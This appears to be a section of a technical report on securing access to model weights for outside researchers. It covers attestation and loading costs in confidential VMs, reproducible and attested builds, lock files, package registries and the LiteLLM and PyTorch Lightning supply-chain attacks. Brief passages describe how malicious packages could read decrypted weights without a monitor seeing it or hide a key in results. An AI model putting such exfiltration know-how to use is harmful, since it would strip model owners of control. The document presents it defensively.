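Attestation itself takes seconds. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 1.16 seconds for an Intel confidential VM with one H200. Their verifier ran on the same host, and they had to skip some checks because their processor was a pre-production model. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes a private-inference system with one H100 that used Intel's remote verification service. The whole exchange took 2.03 seconds normally and 3.31 seconds on a cold start.

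*Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) reports that attestation typically takes under 10 milliseconds for a VM without a GPU. Someone planning a GPU study should allow seconds instead.

Eight GPUs might take about 3 seconds to attest at the same time, or about 26 seconds to attest one after another if each took the full 3.31 seconds. NVIDIA calls attestation "typically a one-time startup event", which is true of a server that runs for weeks, but in the strictest research arrangement it happens once per edit.

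### Loading 744 GB

The example model has 744 billion parameters at one byte each, or 744 GB, which is about the size of GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. When Vultr ran GLM-5 on eight B200s, vLLM reported 89.43 GiB for the model, evidently on each GPU. The total is about 768 GB, so one byte per parameter is a close estimate.

The VM first reads the weights from storage into memory. In *Cloudburst*, an engineer's account of speeding up engine starts on a B200, Finn gives his local disk's speed as 7 to 8 GB/s. At 7 GB/s, reading 744 GB of weights takes 106 seconds. Decryption can keep up, since Asad and Grunseid measured AES encryption at almost 14 GB/s on a single processor core.

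If the weights come over a network, load time depends heavily on the network settings. Misono and colleagues measured 17 gigabits per second into AMD's confidential VM with default settings and 72 with a faster network driver. The 744 GB would take about 350 seconds at the lower rate and 83 at the higher. The test traffic never left the machine, so a real network could be slower.

The weights then go from the VM's memory to the GPUs over an encrypted link. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s per GPU on this link in confidential mode. More processor threads don't help, because each GPU's connection encrypts on one core at a time, and with 16 threads the rate fell to 5.4 GB/s. But each GPU has its own connection, so eight can load their 93 GB shares in parallel, which takes 9 seconds at 10 GB/s. Asad and Grunseid also report 3.5 GB/s for this direction, against 51.6 GB/s without confidential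 mode, and don't reconcile the two confidential figures. At 3.5 GB/s the copy takes 27 seconds, so the slowdown adds less than half a minute.

The extra loading time in confidential mode adds up when a machine loads models all day. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) had one H100 switch between three small models as requests came in. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher without confidential mode, mainly because the machine spent less time loading.

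Loading can also be much slower than the hardware allows. Without confidential mode, a 117 GB model took 531 seconds to load after Finn emptied his machine's caches. At that rate, 744 GB would take 56 minutes. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that copying a compressed 8-billion-parameter model, about 4 GB, into a protected environment without a GPU took up to two minutes.

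Confidential VMs must also accept each page of memory before its first use. Misono and colleagues found that filling 32 GB for the first time took 28 seconds on an AMD confidential VM and 18 on an ordinary VM. Filling it again took almost the same time on both. At that rate, a loader that reads all 744 GB into fresh memory could lose about four minutes. Passing the weights through a small, reused buffer would avoid almost all of that delay.

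After the weights are loaded, the engine still has to import Python libraries, compile and tune GPU kernels, and warm up. In Finn's test, this took 164 seconds from a cold start and 57 seconds when the engine could reuse saved kernels. In the strictest arrangement, those saved kernels would also have to be in the measured image. Finn remarks that launch times creep up because developers sensibly accept slower starts to get faster running. For example, a change described in vLLM's July post prepares a GPU kernel during start-up so that the first user doesn't have to wait for it. This suits a public service, but a researcher who restarts after every edit has to wait for that preparation each time.

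### The sum for one edit

The table combines these figures for a VM with 1 TB of memory and eight GPUs. The well-tuned system runs on Intel, has no GPU delay at boot, attests its GPUs in parallel and reads from a fast local disk. The poorly tuned one has the shortest delay in Red Hat's range, attests its GPUs one at a time and uses the slow network setting.

| Term | Well tuned | Poorly tuned |
|---|---|---|
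| Build and publish (assumed) | 60 s | 300 s |
| Start the VM | 56 s | 600 s |
| Attest the CPU and GPUs | 3 s | 26 s |
| Load: storage to VM | 106 s | 350 s |
| Load: VM to GPUs | 9 s | 27 s |
| Load: start the engine | 57 s | 164 s |
| Total | 291 s (about 5 min) | 1,467 s (about 24 min) |

Loading takes 172 of the 291 seconds in the well-tuned system. Starting the VM takes the longest in the poorly tuned one. Attestation takes 1 to 2% of the total time in both.

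The totals are rough because no single study measured the whole sequence for a model of this size in confidential mode. The engine times come from a model less than a sixth as large, on one GPU, so starting the engine may well take longer. Reports from practice support at least the order of magnitude. Microsoft found that vLLM took about 176 seconds to load and get ready, regardless of how fast the container image arrived. Modal (2026), a company that rents out GPUs by the second, says that starting a GPU service from nothing can take tens of minutes without optimisation.

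In the well-tuned column, confidential mode adds only about one minute of the five, most of it from the slower VM start. The rest is startup time that any large model needs on any machine. The strictest arrangement uses a lot of machine time because it forces a full restart after edits that would normally need none.

### What caching and a warm environment save

A warm environment stays running between edits. The table compares the full restart with two versions of a warm environment, both of which assume the well-tuned speeds and a fresh attestation after each edit. In the first, the VM keeps running with the decrypted weights in its memory, and only the engine restarts. In the second, the model also stays on the GPUs, and only the researcher's script changes. The times exclude running the experiment itself.

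| Edits a day | Full restart, well tuned | Full restart, poorly tuned | VM kept, engine restarted | VM and model kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 min | 2.0 h | 6 min | 15 s |
| 20 | 1.6 h | 8.2 h | 23 min | 1 min |
| 50 | 4.0 h | 20.4 h | 58 min | 2.5 min |

Five edits a day are bearable even on the poorly tuned system. With 20 edits, that system spends a full working day on restarts, and with 50 it spends most of 24 hours. Restarts alone would limit a coding agent working around the clock to 58 edits a day on this system and just under 300 on the well-tuned one. At either limit, the eight GPUs would have no time left for research.

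The build system can prepare the next image while the old VM is still running an experiment, which cuts GPU idle time by a minute or more. The researcher still waits the full time to see the result of the edit.

Keeping the model on the GPUs saves the most machine time, but it means giving up the strictest arrangement, because new code arrives after the hardware has measured the image. Something inside the VM has to measure that code instead, which can be fast. In Schambach and colleagues' system, a kernel module measures each program as it starts. Attesting a program this way added 15 milliseconds on average, although the test program did nothing except exit. Sabanic and colleagues reuse the measurements of parts that haven't changed, which cuts the measuring time to about a quarter of a millisecond for a program that is already loaded.

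Keeping the engine running through a code change is harder with hooks than with separate scripts. vllm-lens runs its hooks inside the engine's process, so a researcher who rewrites one may have to restart the engine unless it can accept new code while running. The restarted-engine column is probably the safer estimate for that kind of work, though it assumes that the VM has enough memory to hold a second copy of the weights.

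Caching an attestation result helps only while the measured image stays the same. *OpenPcc* stores the signed result for about five minutes so that many requests can share one check. After an edit to the image, the stored result describes the old software, and the machine has to attest again.

Finn's fastest method was to save a snapshot of the running engine, without its weights, and restore it later. With the weights held in ordinary memory, the 117 GB model was ready in 9.6 seconds, compared with 88 seconds for a normal warm start. This method relies on pinned memory, which the GPU can read directly at high speed. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential VMs on their system don't support pinned memory for GPU transfers, so the weights would have to take the slower encrypted route. Even at 10 GB/s, transferring a model of Finn's size would take only about 12 seconds, so snapshots may still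 be worth trying. But a snapshot contains code that is already loaded and ready to run, so the owner would need a reference value for it too.

Keeping an environment warm also has drawbacks. Asad and Grunseid found that earlier programs could leave a GPU in confidential mode in a bad state, which slowed later work. One early run showed a 16% slowdown when the true figure was 2%, and after that they restarted the machine before every measurement. A new kernel with security patches takes effect only when the VM restarts, so a team that keeps the same VM running for a month to avoid reloading the weights is still using a month-old kernel.

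## Can two parties build the same research stack and get the same measurement?

Two parties can always get the same measurement by copying the same finished files. Getting the same result by building the files separately from source is much harder, but only separate building ties the measurement to code that someone has read. Separate building works today for scripts and for a carefully made base image, but the two parties will mostly have to copy PyTorch and NVIDIA's libraries.

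### What a matching hash leaves open

Suppose a researcher gives the model owner an image and its source code. The owner's engineers read the source, find nothing wrong, and record the image's hash as the reference value. Every later attestation report matches, but nobody has checked that the image was built from that source. If an intruder on the researcher's build server had added a few lines that copy weights into an output file, the reports would still match, because the owner took the reference value from the altered image.

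Trask and colleagues explain that a user in that situation knows that some fixed software is running but not which software. In their FOSDEM slides, *Reproducible builds for confidential computing* (2024), Malte Poll and Paul Meyer warn that any vendor whose reference values a verifier accepts can attack that verifier by supplying the value for a malicious program. The researcher has the same worry about the owner's inference server, which will read the secret test prompts.

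A reproducible build closes the gap in four steps.

1. The parties agree on the exact source code, dependencies, compiler and build instructions.

2. Each party runs the build on a machine it controls.

3. Each party hashes its own output and calculates the measurement that the hardware should report.

4. They compare results. If these agree, the owner adopts the value it calculated itself and no longer depends on the researcher's build server.

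An owner without time to rebuild the image can ask an auditor to do it. Trask and colleagues point out that a single honest rebuilder who publishes a different result is enough to expose a substituted image. The method has already been applied to SGX, an older TEE from Intel. Trail of Bits' *Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves* (2024) describes the same gap between a program's users and its developers, and works through an example of a reproducible build.

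### Why the same source gives different bytes

Build tools put incidental details into their output, so building the same recipe twice can give different hashes. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, built a small container image for a Python web program twice and got hashes beginning 44c6fb81 and e391a774. Solarin then fixed the base image to an exact hash and the web library Flask to version 3.0.0, and set one date for all the files. After these changes, both builds gave a hash beginning 50d70b92. Later builds may still differ, because the recipe does not fix the versions of the libraries that Flask needs.

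| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | Python stores a time in the bytecode files it compiles | Use the date of the source commit everywhere, or delete the bytecode |
| File order | An archive lists files in whatever order the disk returned them | Sort the names before packing |
| Paths | The linker records the full path of the build folder | Build in the same folder everywhere, or strip the path |
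| Parallel compilation | Jobs finish in a different order, and the next tool takes files as they arrive | Fix the order in which tools combine the files |
| Generated files | Installation logs, font caches, a random machine ID | Delete or empty them before packing |
| Machine details | A program stores the number of processor cores or the kernel version | Remove the value from the build script |
| Moving versions | The recipe asks for the newest release of a library | Fix the exact version and hash |

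Many tools can take timestamps from an environment variable called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH instead of the clock. This is the easiest remedy to apply, but a limited one. Solarin applied it to images that failed to match and examined 954 comparisons that still showed differences. All 954 differed in timestamps or other file metadata, 78% in file order or formatting, 43% in system logs, 37% in caches and databases, and 20% in compiled files.

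The causes of most mismatches are also hard to find automatically. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) searched about 86,000 mismatched packages for four common causes. Build dates appeared in 14.8% of them, but all four causes together accounted for only 19.7%. For the rest, someone has to read the differences to work out where they came from.

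### The same environment is not the same output

Nix is a package manager that treats each build as a function of its inputs. Each build has a recipe that lists the source, dependencies, compiler and instructions. Nix runs it in a sandbox that blocks access to anything else on the machine, then stores the result in a folder whose name includes a hash.

Nix calculates the hash in a folder's name from the build's inputs, so two builds of the same recipe get the same folder name even if their contents differ. A measurement covers the contents, so the key server can refuse one of two parties even when their Nix recipes and folder names are identical.

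Nix recreates environments very reliably. In *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2024) rebuilt 99.94% of the 14,000 packages in a six-year-old collection. In their larger 2025 study, more than 99% of packages built successfully, but between 69 and 91% had identical output, apart from a dip in 2020. They call it a "false myth" that Nix implies bit-for-bit reproducibility.

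In June 2020, the reproducible share of Python packages in the collection fell to 6.01% because an update to the installer pip changed how it compiled Python files to bytecode. The share had recovered to 98.28% by April 2023. A research team that upgraded pip at a time like that would have lost matching measurements for nearly its whole Python stack without changing any research code.

The same environment is usually enough to repeat an experiment. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026) calls two images functionally equivalent if they contain the same components at the same versions. A key server that compares hashes can't use that looser standard.

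### How often rebuilds match

*Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) takes its figures for the Linux distribution Debian from Debian's own dashboard. The figures for packages on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, come from *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026).

| Collection | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian | Packages in the 2017 and 2023 releases | Debian's own tests | 6.1% unreproducible in 2017, 2.0% in 2023 |
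| Nixpkgs, the main Nix collection | 709,816 builds from 17 snapshots, 2017–2023 | Rebuild and compare with the copy published at the time | 69–91% identical, apart from the 2020 dip |
| Container images | 1,123 buildable recipes from 2,000 GitHub repositories | Build twice on the same system | 2.7% identical; 21.3% after fixing timestamps |
| PyPI | 10,449 releases without compiled parts | Rebuild with two tools and compare with the published file | 15.4% and 19.1% of successful rebuilds identical |

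These rates measure different things, which is why the two for Python differ so much. In Nixpkgs, the recipe fixes the build tools, and the researchers repeated the same recipe. On PyPI, each author builds a package in their own way, and a rebuilding tool has to infer which source and tools the author used. Two parties who agree on everything beforehand are much closer to the Nixpkgs case.

Even when each package is very likely to match, the full image may not be. If each Python package had a 98.28% chance of matching, and failures were independent, a stack of 100 packages would have only about an 18% chance of matching in full. This is a rough guide, because real failures tend to share causes, as the pip update shows. Malka and colleagues also made the test easier by downloading a prebuilt build environment for each package, so a mismatch in one package could not spread to those that depend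 on it.

The container test was lenient too, because Solarin built each image twice on one system, whereas an owner and a researcher would use different systems. In a separate test, Solarin rebuilt the official image for the Go programming language from its own recipe. The layer with the Go tools matched the published one, but two of the five layers did not, because of trivial differences in timestamps and metadata.

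Debian's high rate is the result of long work, and according to Hugenroth and colleagues, its first fully reproducible image took twelve years to produce. A research group can build on that work by starting from Debian or Nix packages, but it has to keep its own additions reproducible.

Many of the mismatches on PyPI are harmless. A common one is in the line that names the tool that made the package, such as "setuptools (75.6.0)". A second file lists the hashes of all the others, so a change to that line changes this file too. Dietrich and White's program, which ignores explainable differences, accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds whose source matched the published package.

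The hardware can't exclude a version line from the measurement, but the two parties can both put the published file in the image so that the hash matches. They can then use the comparison as evidence that the file came from its source.

### PyTorch, CUDA and files nobody outside can rebuild

The PyPI study excluded 1,731 releases with compiled parts because such packages are hard to reproduce and neither rebuilding tool handles them. Packages like PyTorch fall into this group. A typical machine-learning package mixes Python with C++ and CUDA code, and whoever rebuilds it needs the same version of every compiler.

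There is little firm evidence about how well this works. None of the studies above gives a rate for PyTorch or for the output of nvcc, NVIDIA's CUDA compiler. Malka and colleagues report results for Python packages as a group, which doesn't show how a large GPU library fared. Anyone who wants to rely on reproducible CUDA code should first compile their own version on two machines and compare the files.

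One typical recipe in Solarin's sample builds llama-cpp-python, a library for running language models, on top of an NVIDIA CUDA image. It leaves package lists and caches in the image and installs the newest version of the build tool CMake. Solarin's suggested correction removes the leftover files but still installs the newest CMake, so a build next month could produce a different image.

Most researchers install PyTorch from a wheel, a package file that someone else has compiled. If both parties use a wheel with the same hash, they start from the same bytes and only have to make installation and packing deterministic. But a matching hash doesn't show that the wheel was built from the published source code. Attackers once hijacked the automated build of ultralytics, a popular computer-vision package, and inserted a cryptocurrency miner into the wheels on PyPI. Two parties could have installed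 the same compromised wheel and found that their hashes matched.

Nobody outside NVIDIA can rebuild its closed libraries and firmware. Trask and colleagues defend trust in closed processor firmware by arguing that every user gets the same version, so an operator can't prepare a special one for a single victim. The argument also works reasonably well for an NVIDIA library if both parties compare its hash with a public release, but this doesn't protect them against a flaw that NVIDIA shipped to everyone.

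The owner's inference code may be closed for commercial reasons, and Gloria Z expects this to make reproducible builds especially hard for AI systems.

### What the Gemini evaluation could not rebuild

The evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite by Trask and colleagues involved closed code and builds that outsiders can't repeat, although the team says every layer above the firmware should be built deterministically from public source. Removing proprietary functions from the inference code would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it. AVERI, the auditing organisation that took part, knew this and accepted the set-up.

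The operating system was also a problem. The trial ran on Confidential Space, Google's ready-made environment for confidential VMs. Google publishes its source code and reference values, and outsiders have validated the build pipeline. However, Trask and colleagues admit that nobody else can reproduce the individual builds, because they take private signing keys as inputs. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI therefore had to trust Google, which owned the model, about both the operating system and the report, although the hardware was meant to make that trust unnecessary.

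Outsiders can't make the same signature because they can't have the signing key. Hugenroth and colleagues add that common signature methods need a new secret random number each time, and making that number predictable could reveal the key. If the signature is inside the image, it changes the image's hash. Google could perhaps publish the signatures for rebuilders to copy in at the right step. But a signature made early in a build affects later files, and Hugenroth and colleagues warn that moving the signing step to the end is not easy.

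### Attested builds

An attested build doesn't require two parties to produce identical output. The build runs once, inside a TEE, and the hardware signs a record of its inputs and outputs. Hugenroth and colleagues describe one such design.

1. A cloud machine starts a new TEE from a public builder image, and the hardware measures the image.

2. A small trusted program inside, the enclave client, starts a sandbox.

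3. The sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions and passes their hash to the client. The client accepts this hash only once, before any of the project's code runs.

4. The sandbox runs the build. Build scripts can execute any code they like, so from this point on the client treats the sandbox as hostile.

5. The sandbox passes the hash of the finished file to the client.

6. The client requests an attestation report that covers the builder image, the source hash and the output hash.

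7. The build service publishes the report with the file and adds it to a public log that nobody can quietly edit.

The model owner can then check a signature and compare a few hashes, which takes almost no time. The design depends on the sandbox because, without it, a malicious build script could change the recorded source hash and make its output appear to come from harmless code.

The team tested the design on eleven programs, including the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five Debian packages that still don't build reproducibly. Building all of them took 1 hour 22 minutes in a sandbox on an ordinary machine and 1 hour 34 minutes in the TEE, which is 14% longer. A hardened sandbox raised the time to 2 hours 14 minutes, or 62% longer. Starting the TEE added about 42 seconds to each build, although a service could avoid this delay by keeping some TEEs ready.

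These timings come from Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which, as Imamura notes, depend on Amazon's hypervisor. The overhead on AMD or Intel hardware could differ.

Kettle (Arko and Asad, 2026) already runs on AMD and Intel confidential VMs. It requires a list of every dependency with its hash, and it combines these hashes with those of the source and compilers in a tree whose top value represents all the inputs. After the build, Kettle writes a provenance document (a record of where the software came from and how it was made) and puts the document's hash and the requester's nonce into the report data. A verifier checks the attestation report, then the document's hash, then the hash of the finished file.

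Kettle can also build private code. The requester verifies the builder VM before sending it the source, much as an owner does before releasing a key. A researcher could use this to hide unpublished methods from the cloud operator. Imamura extends the idea to certifying properties of code without revealing it.

Unlike the earlier design, the current version of Kettle has no sandbox between the build scripts and the program that writes the record. Arko and Asad say that a controller in a separate VM keeps the build away from the record, but by their description Kettle hashes the outputs and writes the record inside the build VM. They list a sandbox as future work. An owner who doesn't trust a researcher's build scripts should wait for the sandbox or use the design by Hugenroth and colleagues. Arko and Asad also give no measurements of the time Kettle adds.

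### Reading the record correctly

Kettle writes its record in the format of SLSA, an industry standard for build security. At SLSA's first level, a record of the build exists. At the second, a hosted build service signs it. The third requires builds to be isolated from each other and build scripts to have no access to signing keys. Kettle aims for the third level, while Hugenroth and colleagues propose a fourth for builds that are attested or reproducible. According to Gloria Z, many projects that can't make their builds reproducible rely on a service such as GitHub Actions, which means trusting its operator.

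An accurate build record can still lead to the wrong source code. Dietrich and White describe a tool that used the signed build record of freezegun 1.5.2, a Python testing library, to find its source. The record named the commit that started the release process, but the version number changed in the next commit, so the tool built version 1.5.1 without any error.

### Whom each method asks the owner to trust

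| | Reproducible build | Attested build |
|---|---|---|
| Trust it removes | The original builder | The build service, its cloud operator and the distributor |
| Trust it adds | At least one honest rebuilder, possibly oneself | The chip maker and the builder image |
| Trust that remains | The compiler, and whoever reviewed the source | The compiler, and whoever reviewed the source |
| Output must be identical | Yes | No |
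| Work for the verifier | A full rebuild | One signature and a few hashes |

A model owner who uses a confidential VM already trusts AMD or Intel with the weights, so an attested build on the same hardware requires little additional trust in the chip maker. The build also needs less protection from the hardware, because the build record has to be genuine but the source usually doesn't have to stay secret. Side-channel attacks that only read memory therefore matter less. Stolen weights can't be taken back, but if someone later finds a flaw that affects builds, the owner can reject files built on the affected firmware and have them rebuilt.

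The builder image is the harder part. If the owner has only a published hash for it, the owner must trust whoever published the hash, which is the original problem again. Imamura therefore requires the builder to be reproducible or at least open to public inspection. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend making the first builder image with a reproducible build that starts from as little existing code as possible. They left this for future work, and their prototype uses a single image of about 1.5 GB that includes the compilers.

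Arko and Asad build each Kettle release with a deterministic set of tools called Stagex, then assemble the VM image from the result by a published recipe. An owner can rebuild the image, calculate its launch measurement, and add that value to a list of accepted builders. A research team then needs full reproducibility only for one builder image, which changes with each Kettle release, rather than for everything the team compiles.

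A malicious compiler can defeat both reproducible builds and attested builds. If both parties use it, they get identical files with the same backdoor, and an attested build accurately records that this compiler made them. To reduce the risk, builders can start from a very small compiler that people can read in full.

The two methods can also be combined. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running one reproducible build on TEEs from several chip makers. If all the results match, a verifier only has to trust that at least one of the makers is honest, without knowing which.

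### Proof without trusting a chip

In *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, Ron and Monperrus (2026) run a compiler inside a program that records each step as a set of equations and produces a short mathematical proof that the steps were correct. The method uses no trusted hardware, and a verifier can check the proof without compiling anything. The verifier still has to trust the mathematics, the software that creates the equations, and the compiler that both sides agreed on.

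All 252 tests compiled and passed verification, but each was a single C file, and 200 were randomly generated. The compiler was ChibiCC, a teaching project of about 10,000 lines. Using the method on PyTorch would mean running NVIDIA's compiler, nvcc, inside the proof system. The proof system accepts only programs built for RISC-V, a simple type of processor, and NVIDIA would have to supply a RISC-V version of nvcc because nobody else has the source. The method can't yet help with a GPU research stack, though the idea is attractive for rival states that don't trust each other's chips.

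### What a team can rebuild after each edit

Parameters, prompts and scripts need no compiler, so the environment hashes the same text that the researcher edits. Both parties can compute the same hash in well under a second. The main risk is that Git can convert line endings between Windows and Linux, which changes the hash. If the script has to go into an image, the build tool can add it as a final layer with a fixed date and leave the other layers unchanged. Rebuilding after every edit is realistic here, even at 50 edits a day.

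Rebuilding Python libraries without compiled parts is manageable as often as people upgrade them. Dietrich and White needed about 24 days to try all 10,449 releases with both tools, or roughly 100 seconds per attempt. That is acceptable for one new library, but a stack of 100 would take nearly three hours, which is too slow to repeat after every edit. Most teams will copy the published file and let someone else check where it came from.

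For a small compiled extension or a researcher's own CUDA kernel, an attested build is the better choice. With the 42-second start, ten such builds a day would add about seven minutes plus compile time. This assumes the builder image contains nvcc, which the owner would have to accept as a closed-source program. Kernels that PyTorch compiles during the experiment are harder to match, because some tuning tools time several versions and keep the fastest, so two identical machines could choose different versions.

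PyTorch itself is too large to rebuild after each edit. Clang, another big C++ project, took 63 minutes to build on 16 virtual processor cores in tests by Hugenroth and colleagues, and PyTorch with its GPU code could well take longer. One attested build per release would be reasonable, and several research groups could share it.

The operating system kernel and the rest of the base image change rarely enough that each new version can get a full reproducible build. Poll and Meyer recommend fixing all packages with a lockfile (a list of exact versions and hashes) and building in a sandbox with tools such as Nix. They advise against Dockerfiles. The virtual firmware can also be reproducible if the cloud operator publishes its source, as Amazon does. The owner and the researcher can't rebuild the closed parts of NVIDIA's driver or the processor firmware, but they can compare hashes or version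 numbers with the maker's.

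## What do pinned dependencies and approved-package registries solve, and what do they slow down?

Most teams will copy published libraries instead of rebuilding them, so someone has to decide which files to copy and when to replace them. Dependency pinning ensures that everyone installs the same files, and an approved-package registry limits them to vetted packages. Together they keep out most unexpected changes, but researchers may wait days for a new library. They do little to stop a researcher from misusing approved packages.

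### From one requirement to a lock file

Suppose a researcher wants to train a probe with scikit-learn, a Python library for small classifiers. The requirements file has one line, "scikit-learn", but the installer fetches five packages.

| Package | Needed by | Versions scikit-learn accepts | Version locked | Contains compiled code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | The researcher | – | 1.7.2 | Yes |
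| NumPy | scikit-learn, SciPy | 1.22.0 or later | 2.3.3 | Yes |
| SciPy | scikit-learn | 1.8.0 or later | 1.16.2 | Yes |
| joblib | scikit-learn | 1.2.0 or later | 1.5.2 | No |
| threadpoolctl | scikit-learn | 3.1.0 or later | 3.6.0 | No |

If the researcher fixes only scikit-learn to 1.7.2, the other four can still change, and a colleague who installs from the same file a month later may get a newer SciPy. A lock file fixes all five. A tool such as pip-compile resolves the whole dependency tree once, then records each exact version and the hashes of the files the installer may use. For version 1.82.6 of LiteLLM, a library for calling many companies' language models, the entry would contain "litellm==1.82.6" and a SHA-256 hash beginning 164a3ef3. Python's standard installer, pip, then rejects any file with a different hash. If one entry has a hash, pip also requires hashes for all the others.

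The hashes matter because a version number doesn't identify a single file. One release often includes a source archive and several wheels for different processors and Python versions, and its owners could once add more files years later. An attacker with a stolen upload token could have added a malicious wheel to an old, trusted release, and a version pin wouldn't have blocked it. Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for releases older than 14 days, according to PyPI's Seth Larson, quoted in Willison (2026). Larson knew of no attack that had used this method.

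*Your AI Gateway Got Owned* (2026) recommends recording the hash of the exact file that someone vetted. Someone still has to vet the file because a compromised wheel also matches the hash recorded from it.

A lock file also works well with attestation. If the measured image contains the lock file and an installer that enforces it, the measurement covers all five packages, even if they arrive after start-up. But upgrading joblib changes the lock file and therefore the measurement.

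### Code that runs at installation

When pip installs a package from a source archive, it may run the project's build script with the user's full permissions. Installing a wheel mostly means copying files. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) accepts PyPI packages only as wheels in its DataLab research environment, which avoids running build scripts.

A malicious wheel can still run code in programs that never use the package. It can leave a .pth file in Python's library folder, and whenever Python starts, it executes any line in such a file that begins with "import".

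Native extensions, the compiled parts of a package, are harder to vet than Python source. A reviewer can open joblib's wheel and read it, but NumPy's wheel contains machine code, including a copy of the linear algebra library OpenBLAS that isn't listed separately in the lock file. To check that code, the reviewer would have to rebuild it or compare it with the source using a binary-analysis tool such as BinDiff. Native code can also read its process's memory directly, including any decrypted weights held there, without calling a Python function that a monitor might be watching.

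A wheels-only rule removes the build script but leaves the reviewer with machine code. In RSE TRE Community's *Project discussion* (2022), people who run secure research environments said that compiled code is no riskier than interpreted code in principle but is riskier in practice, partly because its source code isn't always available.

### LiteLLM, 24 March 2026

Attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which then had over 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an upload token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the project ran Trivy in its automated build pipeline, and that the attackers seem to have bypassed the pipeline and uploaded directly to PyPI.

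The first malicious LiteLLM files appeared at 10:39 UTC. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52, according to FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the attack to PyPI. In version 1.82.7, the malware ran only if a program imported the affected module. Version 1.82.8 used a .pth file, so installing the package was enough to expose a user to the malware (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

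LiteLLM puts the exposure window at about 40 minutes, while lilMONSTER, a security consultancy summarising PyPI's report, gives 2 hours 32 minutes. LiteLLM also warns that anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 may be affected, so it is safer to plan for the longer figure.

LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because its dependencies were pinned to fixed versions. People who installed the newest version of LiteLLM were exposed, as were people who had never chosen LiteLLM but used another package that installed it as an unpinned dependency.

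Signed provenance might have helped too. PyPI lets projects attach a signed record showing that a file came from a particular commit and build service. An installer that required a record from LiteLLM's pipeline would have rejected the two malicious files. However, many projects don't publish these records yet. After the attack, LiteLLM's team did a similar check by hand, comparing published files from version 1.78.0 onwards with their source commits. Signed provenance would have been much less useful against the hijacked build of ultralytics, because the record would have identified the project's real pipeline.

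### PyTorch Lightning, and waiting a week

On 30 April 2026, attackers published malicious versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of PyTorch Lightning, a library that organises training code. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, they were detected in 18 minutes. A lock file that already pinned version 2.6.1 kept the malware out, and the project's advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), told users to pin that version.

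Hashes alone would not have protected someone who made a new lock file during the attack, because the malicious wheels were ordinary PyPI uploads with valid hashes, which the tool would have recorded. The handbook therefore recommends a setting that ignores any release less than seven days old. That setting would have kept out the bad versions of both Lightning and LiteLLM by a wide margin.

A waiting period works because other people install the package first and notice when something is wrong. Malware that activates only inside a confidential VM with very large weights could stay dormant on everyone else's machines for much longer than a week, so somebody has to read the code to catch it.

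LiteLLM's malware would have had trouble sending anything out of an environment without internet access. But a similar program could hide a decryption key, which is typically only 32 bytes long, in a results file. Owners often keep the encrypted weights in less protected storage, so an attacker who had already copied them would need only the key. The owner's software should erase the key from memory before any research package loads.

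### How a package gets into a registry

Secure environments for health and government data have run approved-package registries for years. One well-documented example is the Data Safe Haven, which the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, designed for sensitive research data. A package typically goes through five steps.

1. A researcher requests it. Data Safe Haven's *Software approval policy* asks whether the package is the most widely supported one for its purpose, what it makes possible, and what risks it or its dependencies bring.

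2. Staff scan it. Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues (2022), in *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments*, interviewed operators of secure environments and found that 15 of 19 let researchers bring in code. The checks were mostly manual, with help from virus scanners, programs that analyse code without running it, and trial runs in a sandbox.

3. A person decides. At the Data Safe Haven, a reviewer has to explain any rejection. The reviewer also looks out for name squatting, where someone registers a name close to that of a popular package and hopes that people will confuse the two.

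4. A server inside the environment copies the package. Data Safe Haven's *Safe Haven Management design* describes an earlier set-up with two servers that formed a one-way airlock, so that packages could come in but nothing could go out. A first full copy of PyPI could take two weeks.

5. The researcher installs the package from the internal copy. In NHS England's *Installing software packages*, this is the usual pip command with the address of an internal server, and the environment has no open internet access.

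### Names, versions or hashes

Registries differ in what they approve. Data Safe Haven's *Managing allowlists* describes plain text files with one package name per line and no versions. The list has to include every dependency, so an example allowing three R packages has eight names. UK TRE, a British community of secure environments, has a format for shared lists that adds a version, an approval date and a revocation date. After the attack, LiteLLM published the hashes of the releases it had found clean. An environment could use these hashes as a list of approved files.

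| What the list approves | Example | What a new release needs | LiteLLM 1.82.8, if the list already included LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package name | Data Safe Haven | Nothing | Allowed |
| Exact version | UK TRE format | A new entry | Blocked |
| Exact hash | LiteLLM's list of clean releases | A new entry for each file | Blocked |

Approving packages by name, without specifying versions, is by far the least work, but it means that upgrades, including hijacked releases, reach researchers without anyone approving them. The UK TRE format allows version ranges as well as exact versions, and a range such as "2.6 or later" would have admitted both malicious Lightning releases.

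Exact hashes are the sensible choice for an environment that holds valuable weights. They add only modest work if a tool generates the list from a lock file, since the reviewer then sees the whole dependency tree in one request. Maintaining the list by hand is tedious. The operators in the 2022 discussion complained that each package has many versions, each with its own dependencies, and that people had to know all their tools beforehand.

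### How long approval takes

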